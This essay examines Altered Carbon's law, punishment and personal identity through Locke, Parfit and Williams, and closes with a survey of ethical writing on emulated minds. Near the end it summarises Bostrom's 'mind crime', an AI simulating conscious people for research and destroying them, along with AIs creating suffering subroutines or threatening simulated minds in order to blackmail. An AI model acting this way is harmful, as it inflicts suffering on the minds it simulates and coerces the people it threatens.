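A fairer law might let each Catholic decide in advance whether the police may wake her if somebody kills her. But criminals in both the novel and the series forge this kind of record. In the series they add the Catholic code to a woman's stack, and in the novel somebody forges papers to make two dead people look Catholic. Nisanoğlu argues in *Biopolitics and Commodification of Body and Faith in Altered Carbon* that the series shows faith as well as the body becoming a commodity. The code is a good example, because Kawahara can put it on a woman to stop the police from waking her.

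Forgery is the best argument for the resolution, because it silences people who never chose to be silent. But a court could deal with forgery without a rule that covers sincere believers, by waking a victim only when there was evidence that somebody had faked her conversion. The series ends in much this way. The resolution has already failed when the season begins, but Kawahara confesses to the forgeries, so Mary-Lou can come back, testify and get a new body. As a result, the writers don't have to decide what the police should do about a murdered woman who really was a Catholic.

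In the novel the resolution passes, but Morgan makes it hard to take the other side seriously. The opponent with the biggest part, Kawahara, wants to protect her brothel. She visits the Bancrofts' house in the body of her son Marco, plays tennis and quietly argues against the resolution while UN officials are guests. Nussbaum also thinks that forbidding murder victims to testify is inconsistent with Catholic theology. She doesn't say why, but in the Gospels Jesus raises Lazarus from the dead, and nobody in the story supposes this harmed Lazarus's soul.

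The series portrays believers more sympathetically, for example when Ortega's grandmother asks to stay dead. But Nussbaum finds it "truly bizarre" that a killer then murders Ortega's whole family, apparently so that the plot can have her learn to respect their objection to re-sleeving.

### A sentence in storage

Nussbaum explains that a court in this world puts a convict's mind into storage for years, decades or even centuries instead of sending him to a cell, and that his body becomes the property of the state. Other convicts get it when their own sentences end, or a customer with money rents it. A private citizen who deprives somebody of a body owes the victim another one, while the state takes every convict's body and gives him whatever it has in stock when he is released.

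Ryker was sentenced to two hundred years. The criminals of Licktown say he destroyed suspects' stacks, but Rodrigo Bautista, who sometimes works as Ortega's partner, gives Kovacs a fuller account in *Altered Carbon*. Ryker was investigating the death of a Catholic girl who had washed up from the sea. He was charged with raiding a clinic, shooting some of the staff, then chasing and shooting two people who had escaped. Both had papers identifying them as Catholics, so nobody could revive them to give their side. The papers were forged, and the forger said Ryker had paid for them.

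Bautista thinks somebody faked the payment in virtual, and he is right that Ryker was framed. Kawahara later admits that she set Ryker up to end his investigation. She accused him of a cruder version of what she was doing herself, killing people and using the Catholic exemption to keep them quiet. Ryker was a plausible culprit because he had used the same hacker before, to re-register a yacht he had confiscated from criminals.

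Kovacs shoots up a clinic while wearing Ryker's body and never goes to prison for it, though Ryker is in storage for a similar attack. Ortega has footage of the shooting and threatens Kovacs with it, but the clinic won't let the police investigate. Kovacs keeps working for Bancroft, a Meth, who complains about how much he has had to spend on bribes and payouts.

Ortega pays to keep the body, but Bancroft is still able to rent it. He tells Kovacs that he picked it to get back at her for calling his death a suicide. She has to watch a stranger smoke and get into fights in the body of the man she loves.

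Ryker presumably knows nothing about this at the time. Kovacs says that finding out is worse than waking up in someone else's body for the first time. He describes the rage of knowing that "someone, somewhere, is walking around inside you", and compares it to infidelity and rape. When Ryker is due to return, Kovacs gives Ortega the cigarettes and asks her, as a present, to stop Ryker from smoking again. But other people have also shot at, drugged and beaten the body Ryker will get back, and Kovacs has used it to sleep with Ortega, Ryker's girlfriend.

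### The people who wait

Storage punishes families too. Outside the prison, Kovacs watches a young black family struggle to accept a father who has come back as a middle-aged white man. He remembers waiting with his mother for his own father, who came out in a new body and walked straight past them. He could presumably recognise them, but they didn't recognise him, so he was able to leave without saying anything, and they never saw him again.

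In *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs asks for Irene Elliott's release because he needs a hacker, but a wealthy customer is renting her body, so she is released in a different one. She goes home and spends a night with her husband, and feels that they have both been unfaithful. She tells Kovacs, "I left a body and a family behind. Now I don't have either."

She plans to leave her husband and live alone, and she will do another job only if Ortega helps her get her own body back. By the epilogue she has it, and she and her husband are making plans together again. Morgan doesn't insist on the connection, but getting her body back seems to have helped the marriage more than getting out of prison did. A court would have considered her fully restored the day she left prison, since her mind was complete and she had a working sleeve.

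Irene's early release also shows that people with influence can cut a sentence short. Kawahara arranges it at Kovacs's request, just as Bancroft got Kovacs out with more than a century left to serve. Sullivan, the prison warden, lets Kawahara's agent Trepp plant a tracking tag before Kovacs wakes up. A stored prisoner can't know any of this is happening or complain if the state lends him out.

### Whether a stored prisoner feels anything

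People in storage are almost certainly not conscious. At the start of the novel, Kovacs comes out of storage still fighting the squad that shot him. If he had been awake, he would have had plenty of time to notice that the fight was over. The prison saying about coming out with the feelings you went in with makes sense for the same reason. In the series, Kovacs spends 250 years in storage, which Empey (2021), in *'Nothing is what it seems'*, calls "stasis". When Bancroft offers him a way out, he at first says that he would rather go back, which he would hardly choose so lightly if it meant being awake and alone for centuries.

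A captor could still take a prisoner's recording and run it in virtual, as Kawahara threatens to do with Sarah, but that would be a separate decision and not part of the prisoner's sentence.

A week in storage and two hundred years therefore feel the same to the prisoner. He doesn't age, get bored or have time to regret what he did. The length of the sentence affects only what he finds when he wakes up. After two hundred years, his wife is probably dead, in storage herself, or a stranger who has lived several lives without him.

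Storage does not use up years of a prisoner's life, as an ordinary prison does, but it takes away the people he would have spent those years with. His family, whom no court has convicted, bear most of the suffering. A prisoner with nobody to miss may barely notice the punishment, apart from losing his body and the world he knew.

The state could run its prisoners in virtual instead of storing them. At 240 times real speed, Ryker could serve two hundred years in ten months and come home to an Ortega who had hardly changed. But he would experience all two hundred years in prison, which would probably destroy him, so storage is much more merciful.

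Most people in the novel choose storage for themselves after two lives, so storage alone isn't a punishment. It is a punishment for convicts because they go in before they have finished living and can't decide when to come out or in whose body. Carrasco-Carrasco quotes Fernandez Menicucci's explanation that in the series "the whole point of existing is existing in a body". That explanation fits a prisoner who still had a life to get back to better than it fits the many people who have had enough of bodies.

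People who want to see a criminal suffer get little from storage. When Kovacs's enemies capture him late in *Altered Carbon*, the fight promoter Carnage puts him in an arena and tells the crowd that he is Ryker, though Carnage knows that Kovacs is in Ryker's body. The spectators all have grudges against Ryker and have come to watch him die. SuperSummary's study guide points out that Ryker's sentence doesn't seem to have satisfied any of them.

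### Immortality or money

Critics disagree about what is wrong with this world, and especially about whether the series shows an understanding of it. In *The Embodiment of Law*, Humann (2021) compares the series with Mur Lafferty's novel *Six Wakes* (2017), which details the legal consequences of human cloning. She argues that the way the very rich in *Altered Carbon* put on and throw away bodies calls for a new definition of personhood, and that they manipulate the police and the courts to suit themselves.

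Her second point explains more of the plot. The law already has a workable definition of a person as whoever is on the stack, and for most purposes nobody disputes it. Leila Begin is a person by any definition, but that doesn't help her against Miriam Bancroft. The definition is seriously disputed only over Resolution 653, where the prosecutors regard as a witness a woman the Vatican considers dead.

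Nussbaum admires the novel's careful treatment of crime, punishment and restitution. She notices a society in the background of the crime story where a body is a possession like a car or a phone, which its owner can insure or trade up and the state can sometimes take. She is more critical of the series, which starts from the premise that the rich can live for ever while other people die. She says its conclusion is that "immortality is bad" when it should be that capitalism is.

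Empey and Carrasco-Carrasco both find in the series the criticism of capitalism that Nussbaum misses. Empey reads the series as a warning that fantasies about a posthuman future can reproduce the class politics of the present. She treats the stack as a version of Descartes's division between mind and body, and argues that this division helps capitalism by alienating workers, in this case from their own bodies. Carrasco-Carrasco concentrates on Kovacs, whom other characters call a hired gun and an expensive toy. She thinks his enormous strength gives him no power, because a rich man has paid for his body and decides what it is for.

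The three of them agree more about the premise than this suggests. Nussbaum also says that the world of *Altered Carbon* represents an extreme form of alienation, but she doubts that the series does anything with the idea. The plot partly supports her, since its rebels want to end immortality and seem to care little about who owns the bodies. At the brothel, however, the clients' age matters much less than their money. A man of forty could pay to kill Mary-Lou as easily as a man of three hundred and sixty, and she works there because she needs the money.

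Separating the mind from the body also matters, a point that Empey and Carrasco-Carrasco add to Nussbaum's argument about ownership. The law can treat a killing as damage to property only because everybody agrees that the person is not in the body. Carrasco-Carrasco objects that the series repeats this idea, in Falconer's line "your body is not who you are", without seriously exploring how a body shapes the person in it. The novel does this better, since Irene's marriage suffers when she changes bodies and Kovacs's attraction to Ortega weakens once he leaves Ryker's body.

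Carrasco-Carrasco even disapproves of Kovacs buying Ryker's sleeve back for Ortega at the end of the first season, because she says it supports a system that profits from people's lives. It does, since the state gets paid for returning a man's own body to him. But Ortega wanted Ryker back, and nobody was offering to return him for free.

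## Lost memories and double sleeving

*Altered Carbon* grew out of Morgan's argument with a Buddhist, who thought people suffer in this life for what they did in earlier ones. Morgan told Bullock that since nobody remembers an earlier life, it might as well have been somebody else's, and he couldn't see why anyone should be "paying for someone else's crimes". He built a crime story around this injustice. He wasn't religious, so he needed a machine in place of reincarnation, and he took one from older science fiction, including Robert Sheckley's. Lampadius, in *Immortality and Digital Rebirth in Science Fiction*, also finds much of the premise in Sheckley's *Immortality, Inc.* (1959), where some people change bodies simply because they are tired of the old one.

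Morgan's complaint applies almost literally to Kovacs. He wakes up in Ryker's body and suffers for what Ryker did in it, first at the clinic and later in front of a crowd that has come to watch Ryker die. Few readers would think he deserves this. Bancroft is a harder case, because he shares a name, a fortune and all but the last two days of a very long life with the man whose crime he can't remember.

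The Buddhist could have given a better answer than the one Morgan reports. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue about two thousand years old, the monk Nagasena says that a reborn person is neither the same as the one who died nor a different one, like a lamp flame that burns all night. He imagines a thief who pleads that the mangoes he took are not the ones the owner planted. The king agrees that the thief is still guilty, because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones. In the same way, a new life grows out of an old one and inherits its consequences, whether or not anybody remembers. But this argument works better for debts than for guilt. The owner has a claim on the fruit because it grew from what he planted, but growing out of an earlier life doesn't make someone deserve to suffer for what was done in it.

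### Bancroft's missing two days

Bancroft's stack sends a recording to PsychaSec every forty-eight hours. The key events all happen between two transmissions, and Kovacs pieces them together at the end of *Altered Carbon*.

| Event | What the restored Bancroft remembers |
|---|---|
| PsychaSec receives his last backup | Everything up to this point |
| While he is in Osaka, his wife Miriam makes Sheryl Bostock, who looks after clones at PsychaSec, drug the clone he will return to | Nothing |
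| He goes to Head in the Clouds at Kawahara's invitation and kills a Catholic woman | Nothing |
| Later that night he goes home and shoots himself, destroying his stack before the next backup | Nothing |
| PsychaSec starts the last backup in a new clone | He wakes up with two days missing and thinks somebody murdered him |

Miriam wanted revenge for Bancroft's infidelity. She expected him to look for sex when he got back, and she expected the drug to make him violent enough to kill. Kawahara wanted power over him because he had refused to help her defeat Resolution 653. Even the Bancroft who did the killing was less guilty than he must have felt, since he didn't know that anyone had drugged him. But he was hardly innocent, because he already hurt prostitutes for pleasure, and Miriam's plan depended on that.

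The English philosopher John Locke wrote the classic argument for letting the restored man off. In a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times and places. For Locke, consciousness makes someone the same person, as far back as they can remember an action as their own. If a prince's soul, with all its memories, entered a cobbler's body, Locke says, the result would be the prince and would answer only for the prince's actions. He argues that punishing Socrates awake for thoughts he had in his sleep and never knew about would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. Locke also considers Morgan's case, in which a man is punished now for something he did in another life and cannot be conscious of, and asks, "what difference is there between that punishment,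 and being created miserable?"

By this test the restored Bancroft didn't kill anyone. Locke thought courts were right to punish drunkards for things they claim to have forgotten, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He left the true verdict to God on the Day of Judgment. In Bay City, PsychaSec could check whether Bancroft's forgetting is real, because the company knows when it received the recording.

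Thomas Reid made the best-known objection to Locke in 1785. In his example, a general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Later philosophers repaired the theory by letting chains of overlapping memories count, so the general is the boy because the officer links them. But no such chain connects the restored Bancroft to the killing. Both he and the killer remember being Bancroft at the time of the backup, and neither remembers anything that has happened to the other since.

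Locke's test would give Meths a terrible privilege if courts adopted it. A Meth could murder anyone, shoot himself before the next backup and wake up innocent. But if he had planned the murder before his last backup, he would remember the plan and be about as guilty as a man who had hired a killer. Bancroft made no such plan. A Meth who killed on impulse after a backup would be a harder case. His restored self would not have committed the murder, but he would still be the sort of man who might, which seems a good reason to watch him but not to punish him.

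The restored Bancroft owes something even if he isn't guilty, because he woke up with the killer's house, clones and money. When a murderer dies, his heirs are not to blame, but his victim's family may still have a claim on what he left. The restored Bancroft is in much the same position as those heirs, so he can't really object to inheriting the killer's debts along with his property.

### What the suicide achieved

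Kovacs and Miriam disagree about why Bancroft shot himself. Kovacs thinks he wanted to avoid blackmail, while Miriam blames grief and guilt. Her explanation fits the method better. Destroying his memory removed the guilt, if only because nobody was left to feel it, but Kawahara still remembered that night, and Bancroft could no longer contradict whatever she told him about it.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an influential book on personal identity, describes a very similar case. Some sleeping pills cause a little amnesia. If you take one, you stay awake for an hour, but in the morning you can't remember the second half of it. Parfit says that during that half-hour, your relation to yourself tomorrow is in some respects like your relation to another person. If you solve a problem then, you can't just decide what to do, but have to write yourself a letter.

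Bancroft's last night was like that half-hour. The man who felt the guilt kept feeling it until he died, and the man who woke up had no guilt to escape, so nobody felt any relief. At most, he spared a successor from it, as a father might hide something terrible from his son. Bancroft might not have seen it this way, since he thinks of all his lives as one, and he may have pulled the trigger expecting to wake up feeling better.

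Lampadius compares losing the time since a backup with going back to an old saved game. But a player who reloads a game remembers how the last attempt went wrong, whereas Bancroft, like the character in the game, remembers nothing that happened after his backup.

Bancroft also left no letter, because any explanation would have brought the guilt back. Once restored, he could therefore decide that somebody had murdered him, and he hired an Envoy to find out who. The suicide had hidden his crime from him, and he was the only person with both the motive and the money to have it uncovered.

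Philosophers who reject Locke's memory test still disagree about what the restored Bancroft deserves. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit suggests that a convict deserves less punishment when he has few psychological connections to the man who committed the crime. The restored Bancroft has no memory of the crime but almost all of the killer's character, so on this view he has only a partial excuse. Parfit (2007), in *Is personal identity what matters?*, still holds that such psychological connections matter morally and that identity itself does not. Sebo (2014), in *The Just Soul*, agrees that identity doesn't matter in morality but argues that physical, psychological and narrative continuity don't matter either. One of his examples is a person divided into a day self and a night self, much like Locke's case of two selves who share a body but no memories. If Sebo is right, a court couldn't settle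 what the restored Bancroft deserves by measuring his continuity with the killer.

### The two Kovacses

In *Altered Carbon*, Irene Elliott helps Kovacs copy himself into a second body before the assault on Kawahara. The Kovacs in Ryker's body goes to Miriam's island as a distraction while the copy attacks the airship. The night before, they drink together. The copy wants to talk openly, but the Kovacs in Ryker's body will discuss only the plan. Double sleeving is illegal, so only one of them can continue afterwards. They could have their minds grafted into one, but neither likes the idea. They agree to compare memories later and decide whose are worth more.

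The grenade that destroys Kawahara's stack also kills the body of the Kovacs who is holding her. His own stack must survive, because he narrates the attack. Afterwards the two copies of Kovacs spend hours in virtual trying to decide which of them will continue, and finally settle it with a game of scissors, paper, stone. The one from the airship wins and takes over Ryker's body, and the other is gone, although his body was in no danger.

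This is close to Parfit's central example, which he first used in *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971). In the version in *Reasons and Persons*, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and picking one would be arbitrary. But it seems absurd to say that he has died, because if only one transplant had worked, everyone would agree that he had survived. "How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks. He concludes that identity isn't what matters. In *Who do you think you are?*, Parfit (1992) explains that division ends the man's identity, but he loses nothing worth having in survival because his psychology continues in both people.

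Bernard Williams drew a different lesson from duplication in a 1957 paper. He imagined a man, Charles, waking up with all of Guy Fawkes's memories. If that could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert, and they couldn't both be Guy Fawkes. So having the memories is not enough to make Charles Guy Fawkes, even if Robert has none of them. Williams assumes that whether Charles is Fawkes can't depend on what happens to somebody else. Parfit (2007), in *Persons, bodies, and human beings*, rejects that assumption. Identity can depend on other people, just as being an only child depends on having no siblings.

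Others doubt that a person survives being copied at all. Hacker (2004), writing on a personal blog with *Altered Carbon* among his examples, argues that memories are only information, and that moving them to another body doesn't move the person. Patrick Hopkins, whom Lampadius cites, warns that a copy is a duplicate and not necessarily a continuation, so uploading your mind won't help you avoid death. If they are right, the problem goes beyond double sleeving, because Kovacs died the first time somebody sent him to another planet as data and has been a series of different people since. Only the Catholics in the novel behave as if this were true.

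Parfit's view is harder to accept for the copy who has to die. The section of *Reasons and Persons* on personal identity opens with a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. As the philosopher Beck points out, the machine in the first version destroys the original cells while it records them, so there is never a duplicate. In the second version, the traveller leaves the scanner with a damaged heart and a few days to live, and can talk to his replica on Mars. Parfit thinks the traveller should regard dying while his replica lives on as about as good as ordinary survival, though he admits this is hard to believe.

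The two Kovacses clearly don't believe that the losing copy would give up only a few days of memories. If they did, they would hardly need hours to discuss the choice, and merging would be the obvious answer because it would save both sets of memories. Instead they draw lots, as people do when only one of them can live. The survivor tells Miriam that he still doesn't feel right about it, but he lets her go unpunished because the copy who stayed with her asked him to. Unlike Bancroft, who left his successor nothing, this Kovacs left a request, and the survivor treats it like a friend's last wish.

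In *Altered Carbon*, the simulation of Kovacs that questions Miller has all of Kovacs's memories up to the moment he left Miller, and Kovacs worries that it might become self-aware. Soon afterward, he deliberately creates another mind and has either it or its twin erased.

The survivor also ends up paying for the other copy. At the end of the book the Bancrofts' lawyer warns him to stay away from the family, and he realises that Bancroft knows about the island and is jealous. He has no memory of the island and never went there. (He did sleep with Miriam before the copying, so he isn't quite as innocent as Morgan's reborn sinner.)

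In *Woken Furies*, according to Publishers Weekly, Kovacs has to fight a hired killer who is a younger version of himself. The two men have the same early life, and both can fairly be held responsible for it. But the younger one did none of what the older one did later, and Locke would no more blame him for it than he would blame a man for what his twin did.

### The assassin and his brother

In the series, Dimi the Twin treats his copy, who died attacking Kovacs at the hotel, as a brother. Van Maaren describes Dimi as a hired gun who split his mind in two, risking real death, the penalty for double sleeving. She reads his divided mind as a picture of what capitalism does to people by always demanding more of them. She also compares him to the Patchwork Man, a creature made from murdered children who has to work for their father in a children's story from Kovacs's home world.

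Dimi is furious about the other Dimi's death, even though he is still alive himself, with the same childhood, skills and enemies. If all that matters is that somebody continues, the copy has served its purpose. His anger makes sense if the dead man had a life of his own. By the time of the attack the two Dimis had lived apart and done different things, and the survivor can't remember any of what the other one did. Parfit could accept most of this, because the psychological connections that matter in his theory weaken as copies diverge, so the longer two copies live separately, the more is lost when one dies. Dimi's grief is still stronger than Parfit's theory would suggest, since the two began as the same man.

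The novel's version of the assassin, Kadmin, is less clear evidence, because he has his own deaths to resent rather than a brother's. In *Altered Carbon*, both of the killers who die at the hotel are Kadmin, so no twin survives to mourn the other. The police restart him in virtual to question him, but he escapes. He comes back for Kovacs in a body made for fighting, and this time Kovacs destroys his stack.

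### Whether to fear pain you won't connect with yourself

The other copies in these stories die quickly. Torture raises a further question, because a captor can offer to remove the memory of it. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), Williams asks the reader to imagine a captor who says he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened, and you stay frightened when he adds that by then you won't remember this warning. He then says that you will forget your whole life and have a different character and false memories. Finally, he says that the new memories will be those of another living person, copied from that person's brain. Williams finds no step at which it would be sensible to stop being afraid. Losing your mind before the torture sounds like a second misfortune, and someone with very little memory or character can still feel pain.

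But if the other person receives your memories in exchange, the last step is the sort of body swap that happens every day in Bay City. In this version, which Williams describes first, two people are about to exchange minds, and afterwards one body will get $100,000 while the other is tortured. Most people choosing selfishly beforehand would want the money to go to the body that will have their memories. The same events seem to justify opposite fears, depending on how they are described. Williams leans hesitantly towards fearing for one's original body.

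Robert Nozick's proposed solution in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) is that a person continues as their closest successor, if that successor is close enough. While the captor is only wiping your mind, the body in the chair is your closest successor. Once somebody else wakes up with all your memories, that person is closer. Parfit replied to Williams by questioning his demand for a line between survival and death. Williams's steps can be made as small as you like, and it is hard to believe that one more altered memory could make the difference. Somewhere in the middle, there may be no answer to whether the victim is you.

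Suppose the pianist's captor tells her on Tuesday that he will erase the day from her mind and then break her hand. Williams is surely right that she should still be afraid. In the usual restore, however, the captor hurts her first and then destroys her, and her insurers start Monday's recording in another body. Williams's argument doesn't show that the woman who wakes up is the one whose hand was broken, because it ties her fear to what happens to her original body, which stayed with the captor.

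In virtual, even that distinction blurs. Erasing Tuesday from a running mind may have the same result as stopping the mind and starting Monday's recording on the same machine. A theory that relies on the body is little help in telling the two apart, because the body is simulated.

The pianist has a stronger reason to be afraid on Monday evening, while the recording runs. Locke would point out that the captive on Tuesday will remember being her, and Parfit would add that the captive will have her character and intentions. On either account, both the captive and the woman who wakes up in a hospital bed on Wednesday are her future. If the captor restores the recording ten times, she has ten ordeals to dread. The theories differ only from the viewpoint of the woman in the hospital, looking back.

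### Pain that nobody remembers

A captor who argued that a restore leaves nothing to complain about would be combining three separate claims: that the pain wasn't bad while it lasted, that it wasn't bad for the woman who woke up, and that nobody is owed anything for it. He could point out that the pianist has two good hands, that she remembers no pain, and that he may have forgotten it himself.

The captive felt her hand break on Tuesday, and no later change to a recording could make that less bad. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a hospital where surgeons must operate without anaesthetic and then give patients a drug to make them forget. A patient wakes up unsure whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, and he hopes it was yesterday. He prefers the longer operation because it would be over, so the captor can't use his preference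 to prove that forgotten pain hardly counts. Parfit uses the case to ask whether it is rational to care more about the future than the past. If the hospital offered a choice beforehand between an anaesthetic and the drug for forgetting, anyone would choose the anaesthetic.

Whether it was bad for the restored woman is much less certain. If she is the person who was in the chair, she had a terrible day that she can't remember, and it was bad for her in the way a forgotten childhood illness was bad for the adult. Locke would say it didn't happen to her. Parfit's reasoning about the sleeping pill implies that she and the captive are related in some respects like two different people. Either way, she can certainly suffer from the consequences. The captor may now know her secrets, and she may learn what happened and be afraid to go out.

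The captor gains nothing by siding with Locke, or with Morgan against the Buddhist. If a life you can't remember belonged to somebody else, then the woman in the chair was a different person from the woman in the hospital. She had all of the pianist's past and one day of her own, and she never got out. A captor who uses this argument to deny hurting the woman in the hospital is admitting that he tortured and killed another woman.

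Someone is also owed amends, whichever theory of identity is correct. If the debt disappeared with the memory, a torturer could cancel it by destroying his victim's stack, and would owe less for doing more harm. Real law avoids this in many American states by letting a dead person's estate sue for pain they suffered before dying, even though they can't receive the money. The restored pianist has at least as good a claim as an heir, so she can collect for Tuesday even though she didn't live through it. Similarly, the restored Bancroft can owe money for a killing he didn't commit.

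Other people also have reason to care. In another of Parfit's examples, a man in exile hears that his mother faces months of terrible pain before she dies. The next day he learns that the news was late, and that she has already suffered and died. He would be glad to have his own pain behind him, but Parfit thinks he would feel little relief that hers is over. The pianist's family could likewise feel little relief that Tuesday is over, even while she sits at the piano, apparently unharmed.

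But someone first has to find out what happened. Bancroft was missing two days of memory, his head had been destroyed, and he could afford a detective. The pianist might have only a gap in her diary and a bill from her insurers, and any recording of what happened to her would belong to the man who did it.

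## The same dangers in writing about real digital minds

Nobody can yet record a human mind, but philosophers and neuroscientists have spent years considering what people might do to a recorded one. Most focus on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to build a working model of it and running that model on a computer. If this worked, the resulting mind, called an emulation or an upload, would be about as easy to copy, pause and restart as any other program.

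### Backups and pain

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started out running computer simulations of neural networks. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his computer one evening and wondering whether deleting the network on it counted as killing something. He decided the network was simpler than the bacteria he squashed by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough one might be worth caring about.

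*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Under this principle, as BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg suggests giving such animals virtual painkillers or building them without a pain system. The staff of Morgan's clinic use the same kind of control over a simulated body to make Kovacs easier to hurt.

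In Sandberg's view, backups make death less bad but do nothing about pain. He told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation that dies and restarts from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, so he calls this a partial death. Any suffering beforehand is still as bad as a human's. Bancroft dies a partial death when he shoots himself. The grading of killings under Bay City's law depends on whether the victim can come back and largely leaves out the suffering.

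Sandberg leaves open the case of volunteers. An emulation might agree to a very painful or lethal experiment, expecting the scientists to delete the suffering copy and start a backup. Current views on self-experimentation rule this out, though he points out that ideas about acceptable suffering and risk have changed before. But the copy in the experiment may change its mind. If it begs the scientists to stop, they have to decide whether the earlier consent outweighs the plea. Volunteers today can usually withdraw whenever they like, and it is hard to see why a copy should lose that right just because somebody plans to delete it.

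Early scans could also be faulty and produce brain-damaged human emulations, which Sandberg thinks people would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he is unsure whether scientists could store them while trying to make better ones. Lizzie Elliot is in roughly this position in the series. Poe has plenty of time for her, but a laboratory with a hundred failed scans might not have enough time for each one.

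### Who controls the machine

Stored minds also have a security problem, and Prisco (2012) does cite Morgan on it. In *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, he describes what he considers the worst fate in Morgan's universe, in which a sadist gets a bootleg copy of your stack and tortures you, or thousands of copies of you, forever. Prisco favours uploading, but he thinks anyone who believes an upload could live on after death must also accept that such a "virtual hell" is possible.

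He is responding to the science fiction writer Nigel Seel, who also mentions Morgan and who invented three criminal cases set in a future with uploading, including that of a "Bed-Sit Torturer". Seel warns, "The moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control." He compares an upload to money in a bank, which is also data that someone else looks after. Unlike stolen money, which a bank can refund, a month of torture can't be undone.

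Both men would like their uploads to have strong encryption, location tracking, and a self-erase function in case of theft. Morgan's stacks seem to have none of these, since Kovacs can carry off Miller's head and start him up. Encryption would probably have saved Miller. It would be less use to a mind already running, because a computer normally has to decrypt a mind to run it, and whoever controls the computer can then do what they like. Self-erasure protects the upload by killing it, but many people would prefer that to the clinic.

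Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider whether researchers should publish emulation technology openly. They tentatively favour openness because they think it would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure. But they say openness may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

Private control also makes cruelty easy to hide. *Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people already say online that they enjoy putting language-model characters through gory or distressing scenes. The writer takes no position on whether this is already wrong, but fears a future in which extreme sadism against minds that can suffer is as easy as sharing images of child abuse is now. Others have objected that anyone can already torture an animal in secret. The writer replies that somebody could design a digital mind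 to suffer far more than biology allows. The captors in Morgan's novel choose a sensitive body for Kovacs, but his pain is still recognisably human.

### Suffering on a larger scale

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider suffering on a much larger scale. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome involving severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. They start from the ordinary idea that some fates are worse than death, such as long torture followed by death, and argue that a whole civilisation could meet such a fate.

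An s-risk can arise even if only a tiny fraction of minds suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If captors tortured one in a trillion of them, there would be ten trillion victims, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. In Morgan's world, a kidnapper who ran a thousand copies of Sarah for a year, with virtual time passing 240 times faster than real time, would inflict 240,000 years of torture. Nobody in the novels tries this, though nothing about the technology seems to prevent it.

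Some of their scenarios are still close to Morgan's. They imagine a society that keeps criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, which is what Kovacs does to the priests on a small scale. They also imagine an AI that mistreats minds, or threatens to, to blackmail others, which is how Kawahara uses Sarah.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an advanced AI a modest fallback goal in case its main goal fails. They warn against a goal like reducing suffering, because rival AIs could then create suffering to coerce the AI. Kovacs is open to blackmail over Sarah in the same way, because others know he cares about her.

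Sotala and Gloor expect simulated minds to be cheap enough to exist in enormous numbers, whereas Morgan's Kawahara kills real women because running virtual ones costs more. Her motive fits an argument by West (2017), which Sotala and Gloor cite as an opposing view. West says that people are "not evil, just lazy" and are cruel mostly when cruelty is the easiest way to get what they want. West hopes that better technology will make cruelty unnecessary, as meat grown from cells could replace factory farming. Cheaper computers might well save the women on Kawahara's airship, but the virtual women who replaced them would still suffer if they could feel.

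### Harm that nobody intends

Nearly everyone who suffers in *Altered Carbon* does so because somebody wants them to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, also warns of incidental risks, in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing another large goal. Morgan writes less about this kind of suffering, perhaps because a detective story needs a culprit.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on advanced AI, contains the best-known example. As Sotala and Gloor summarise it, an AI that wants to study human psychology creates simulated people detailed enough to be conscious. It puts them in various situations to see what they do, and destroys them afterwards. Bostrom calls this mind crime. The AI can do this purely for research, without any malice towards the people it simulates.

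Kovacs risks a small mind crime when he has the Hendrix simulate him to question Miller, so he takes care that the simulation won't become self-aware. He has a conscience and makes only one simulation, but an AI might run billions, and it would have no reason to take the same precaution if it put no value on avoiding suffering.

Bostrom also imagines an economy in which emulations do most of the work. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be the most productive, competition could fill the world with them. He asks readers to imagine running on a steep treadmill with more than 49 years left until their next break, when they will also die. Bostrom doesn't think this is inevitable. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulated workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on whether happy workers are also good for business. In *Broken Angels*, the dealers who sell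 dead soldiers by weight are no more malicious than Bostrom's employers, but the soldiers, unlike the emulations, feel nothing.

The victims in this literature may not resemble people. Sotala and Gloor discuss "suffering subroutines", worker programs that an AI might build to feel pain because pain was the most efficient way to guide them. They also give factory farming as an example of technology creating new suffering, and cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider "super-patients", beings with a higher moral status than humans. Harming one could be worse than harming a person, even if it didn't look like anything we would normally pity.

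The closest case in *Altered Carbon* is the artificial intelligence that Kovacs kills at the virtual brothel. It had done nothing to him, and it dies as a side effect of a plan to rescue somebody else.

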